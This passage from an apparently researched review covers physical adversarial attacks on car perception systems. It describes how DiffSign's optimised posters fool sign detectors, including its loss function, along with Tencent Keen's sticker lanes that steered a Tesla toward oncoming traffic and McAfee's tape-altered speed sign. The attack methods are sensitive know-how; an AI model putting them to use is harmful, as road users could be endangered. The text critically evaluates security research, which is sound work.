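With both changes, the average violation rate over six combinations of attack, detector and speed rose from zero to about 72%. Correcting the sizes alone raised it to 20%, and restricting the range alone raised it to 28%. The redesigned FTE patch made the YOLOv5 car run the sign in all ten trials at 35 mph, but in only one of ten at 25 mph, even with an extra smoothness penalty. A slower car can brake later, as in the low-speed LiDAR test, and this patch was weak at close range.

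The original result of zero violations also does not hold in every setup. With gentler braking and trackers that drop objects sooner, the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 20% and 50% of runs. In a separate test with patterned shirts digitally added to footage of pedestrians, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. The paper's comparison includes no collision rate for an ordinary shirt.

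These tests assumed white-box access. The later study left the redesigned patches out of its tests on commercial cars because the patches had not been shown to fool unfamiliar models.

### Generated pictures that cars display as signs

If appearing attacks are easier, they should do better on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. Its method, DiffSign, produces posters that resemble street art or advertising but make a detector report a traffic sign.

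DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to match a written description. The description might be of a STOP sign with a ghost painted on it in place of the word. After each picture, the program computes

L = 1 − cos(a, b) + λ · average of [max(0, T − s)]²

Here a is a numerical summary of the picture, b is a summary of the words that describe the disguise, and cos measures how similar they are. s is the detector's confidence in the target sign, and T is the confidence it needs to report one. Lowering L makes the ghost easier to recognise and pushes the detector's confidence up to T. The program lowers L by adjusting the image model's starting noise and one of its text inputs rather than individual pixels. For signs that the model rarely saw in training, such as Chinese speed limits, the program can start from a picture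 of the real sign and replace the number with, say, a robot.

Ma and colleagues printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table gives the share of frames in which the YOLOv5 detector reported the false sign.

| False sign | Sun, 18,000 lux | Cloud, 7,000 lux | Night, 80 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

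The researchers then drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times in each scenario, with the poster either ahead of the car or to the side. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The car's display showed a false 5 km/h or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The paper does not break this figure down by car or scenario. An experimenter in the back seat recorded only what the display showed, so it is unknown whether either car would have slowed down.

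The contrast with 6.67% for hiding attacks fits the theory of spatial memorisation, but it does not isolate memorisation as the cause, because the attacks and most of the signs were different, and the cars may have been too. The three studies also share two authors, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, so a test by an unrelated team would be valuable.

Nobody drove the cars past a harmless poster of the same size as a control, but digital tests provide a partial substitute. Across eight detectors, DiffSign pictures caused a false STOP sign detection in 82.7% of cases, compared with 15.3% for pictures that an earlier method generated from the same description without guidance from a detector. The optimisation therefore accounts for most of the effect, at least on academic models.

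Some of the remaining effect may come from resemblance to a real sign. Ma and colleagues removed individual features from the description of a STOP sign. With only the word removed, the detector reported a STOP sign in 82% of the pictures, while people did so in only 19% of their answers. The attack exploits this difference, since people read the word while the detector relies more on shape and colour. A plain red octagon would be a useful control in tests of a commercial car.

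The posters are also more conspicuous than the paper suggests. Of 121 people shown the images, only 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real STOP sign, but only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. A driver who glances at a poster may be less critical, though, than someone studying a picture.

A simulated driving test shows that one moment of success is not always enough. A DiffSign poster made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while posters from earlier methods, including SIB's, never did. The detector recognised SIB's poster only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. SIB's appearing attack scores 87.6% on SysAA, a metric that counts late detections as successes. This is reasonable for a dashboard display, but an attacker who wants the car to brake has to fool it early enough.

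### Demonstrations on Teslas

Security companies had staged physical attacks on commercial cars before these studies. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks through a Tesla's cameras, along with a software attack that let the team steer the car with a gamepad.

Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a lane marking from a Tesla. In digital images, it could make the line disappear only with strong changes. On a real road, patches around the line also removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest arrangement that worked was so conspicuous that the lab expected a driver to notice it. The lab concluded that the car's lane recognition was robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

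Adding a false lane was much easier. Three small squares added to a camera image made the software detect a lane with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the ground at a junction. A car using Autosteer, Tesla's steering assistance, treated the stickers as a continuation of its right-hand line and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

This demonstration went further than most academic tests because the car itself changed direction. However, the lab did not report the number of attempts in the lane tests, the success rate, or a control with the same stickers arranged differently. The stickers formed a dashed line, so the car may have detected them much as it detects ordinary paint. The lab's strongest criticism is that the car should have ignored the line if it knew the line led into oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that a driver can override the system at any time with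 the steering wheel or brakes, which addresses the likely harm but does not dispute that the car followed the stickers.

For the other camera attack, the lab tried to switch on the windscreen wipers of a dry car. The car detected rain with a neural network that scored camera images. By feeding altered images directly into the computer, the team raised one image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with changes that were hard to see. Those changes could not be reproduced physically because they covered the entire view, so the team placed a television in front of the car and used the car's own scores to adjust the picture, much as Biton and colleagues later did with a projector. Fine black and white dots had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve them, but a coarser texture resembling water or stone started the wipers. Tesla objected that drivers would not encounter a television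 directly in front of the windscreen.

Researchers at McAfee, a computer security company, reported a simpler attack in February 2020. They used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the camera system did not make the mistake. Mobileye, which made the system, argued that the altered sign could also fool a person. If so, the attack is closer to forging a sign than to exploiting a weakness specific to machine learning. The demonstration still shows that a misread sign could change the speed of a car on sale at the time, but a staged test of one alteration cannot show how often this would happen.

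### Tyres on aircraft and malicious use

The best-known possible use of adversarial examples outside research is military. Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the aircraft.

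Her remarks are evidence of what a US official believed about the models, but they do not include detection rates with and without tyres. The Russian forces' purpose is also uncertain. Other observers had suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. If the aim was to confuse image recognition, the tyres fit the definition of a physical adversarial example, though they probably work by covering the aircraft's outline and not through an optimised pattern. A fair test would compare images of the same aircraft with tyres, with another covering of the same size, and with nothing on the wings.

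None of the studies or demonstrations described here documents a confirmed malicious attack of this kind on a road vehicle. In 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab published a statement from Tesla saying that the company had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research. This is Tesla's own account, and it covers only the period before the statement.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because none of these teams looked for attacks on public roads. Such attacks would also be hard to identify. A driver whose car missed an altered sign would see only an empty display, just as they would after an ordinary detection error. To tell an attack from an ordinary error, an investigator would need the camera's recorded frames, the altered sign and evidence of who changed it and why.
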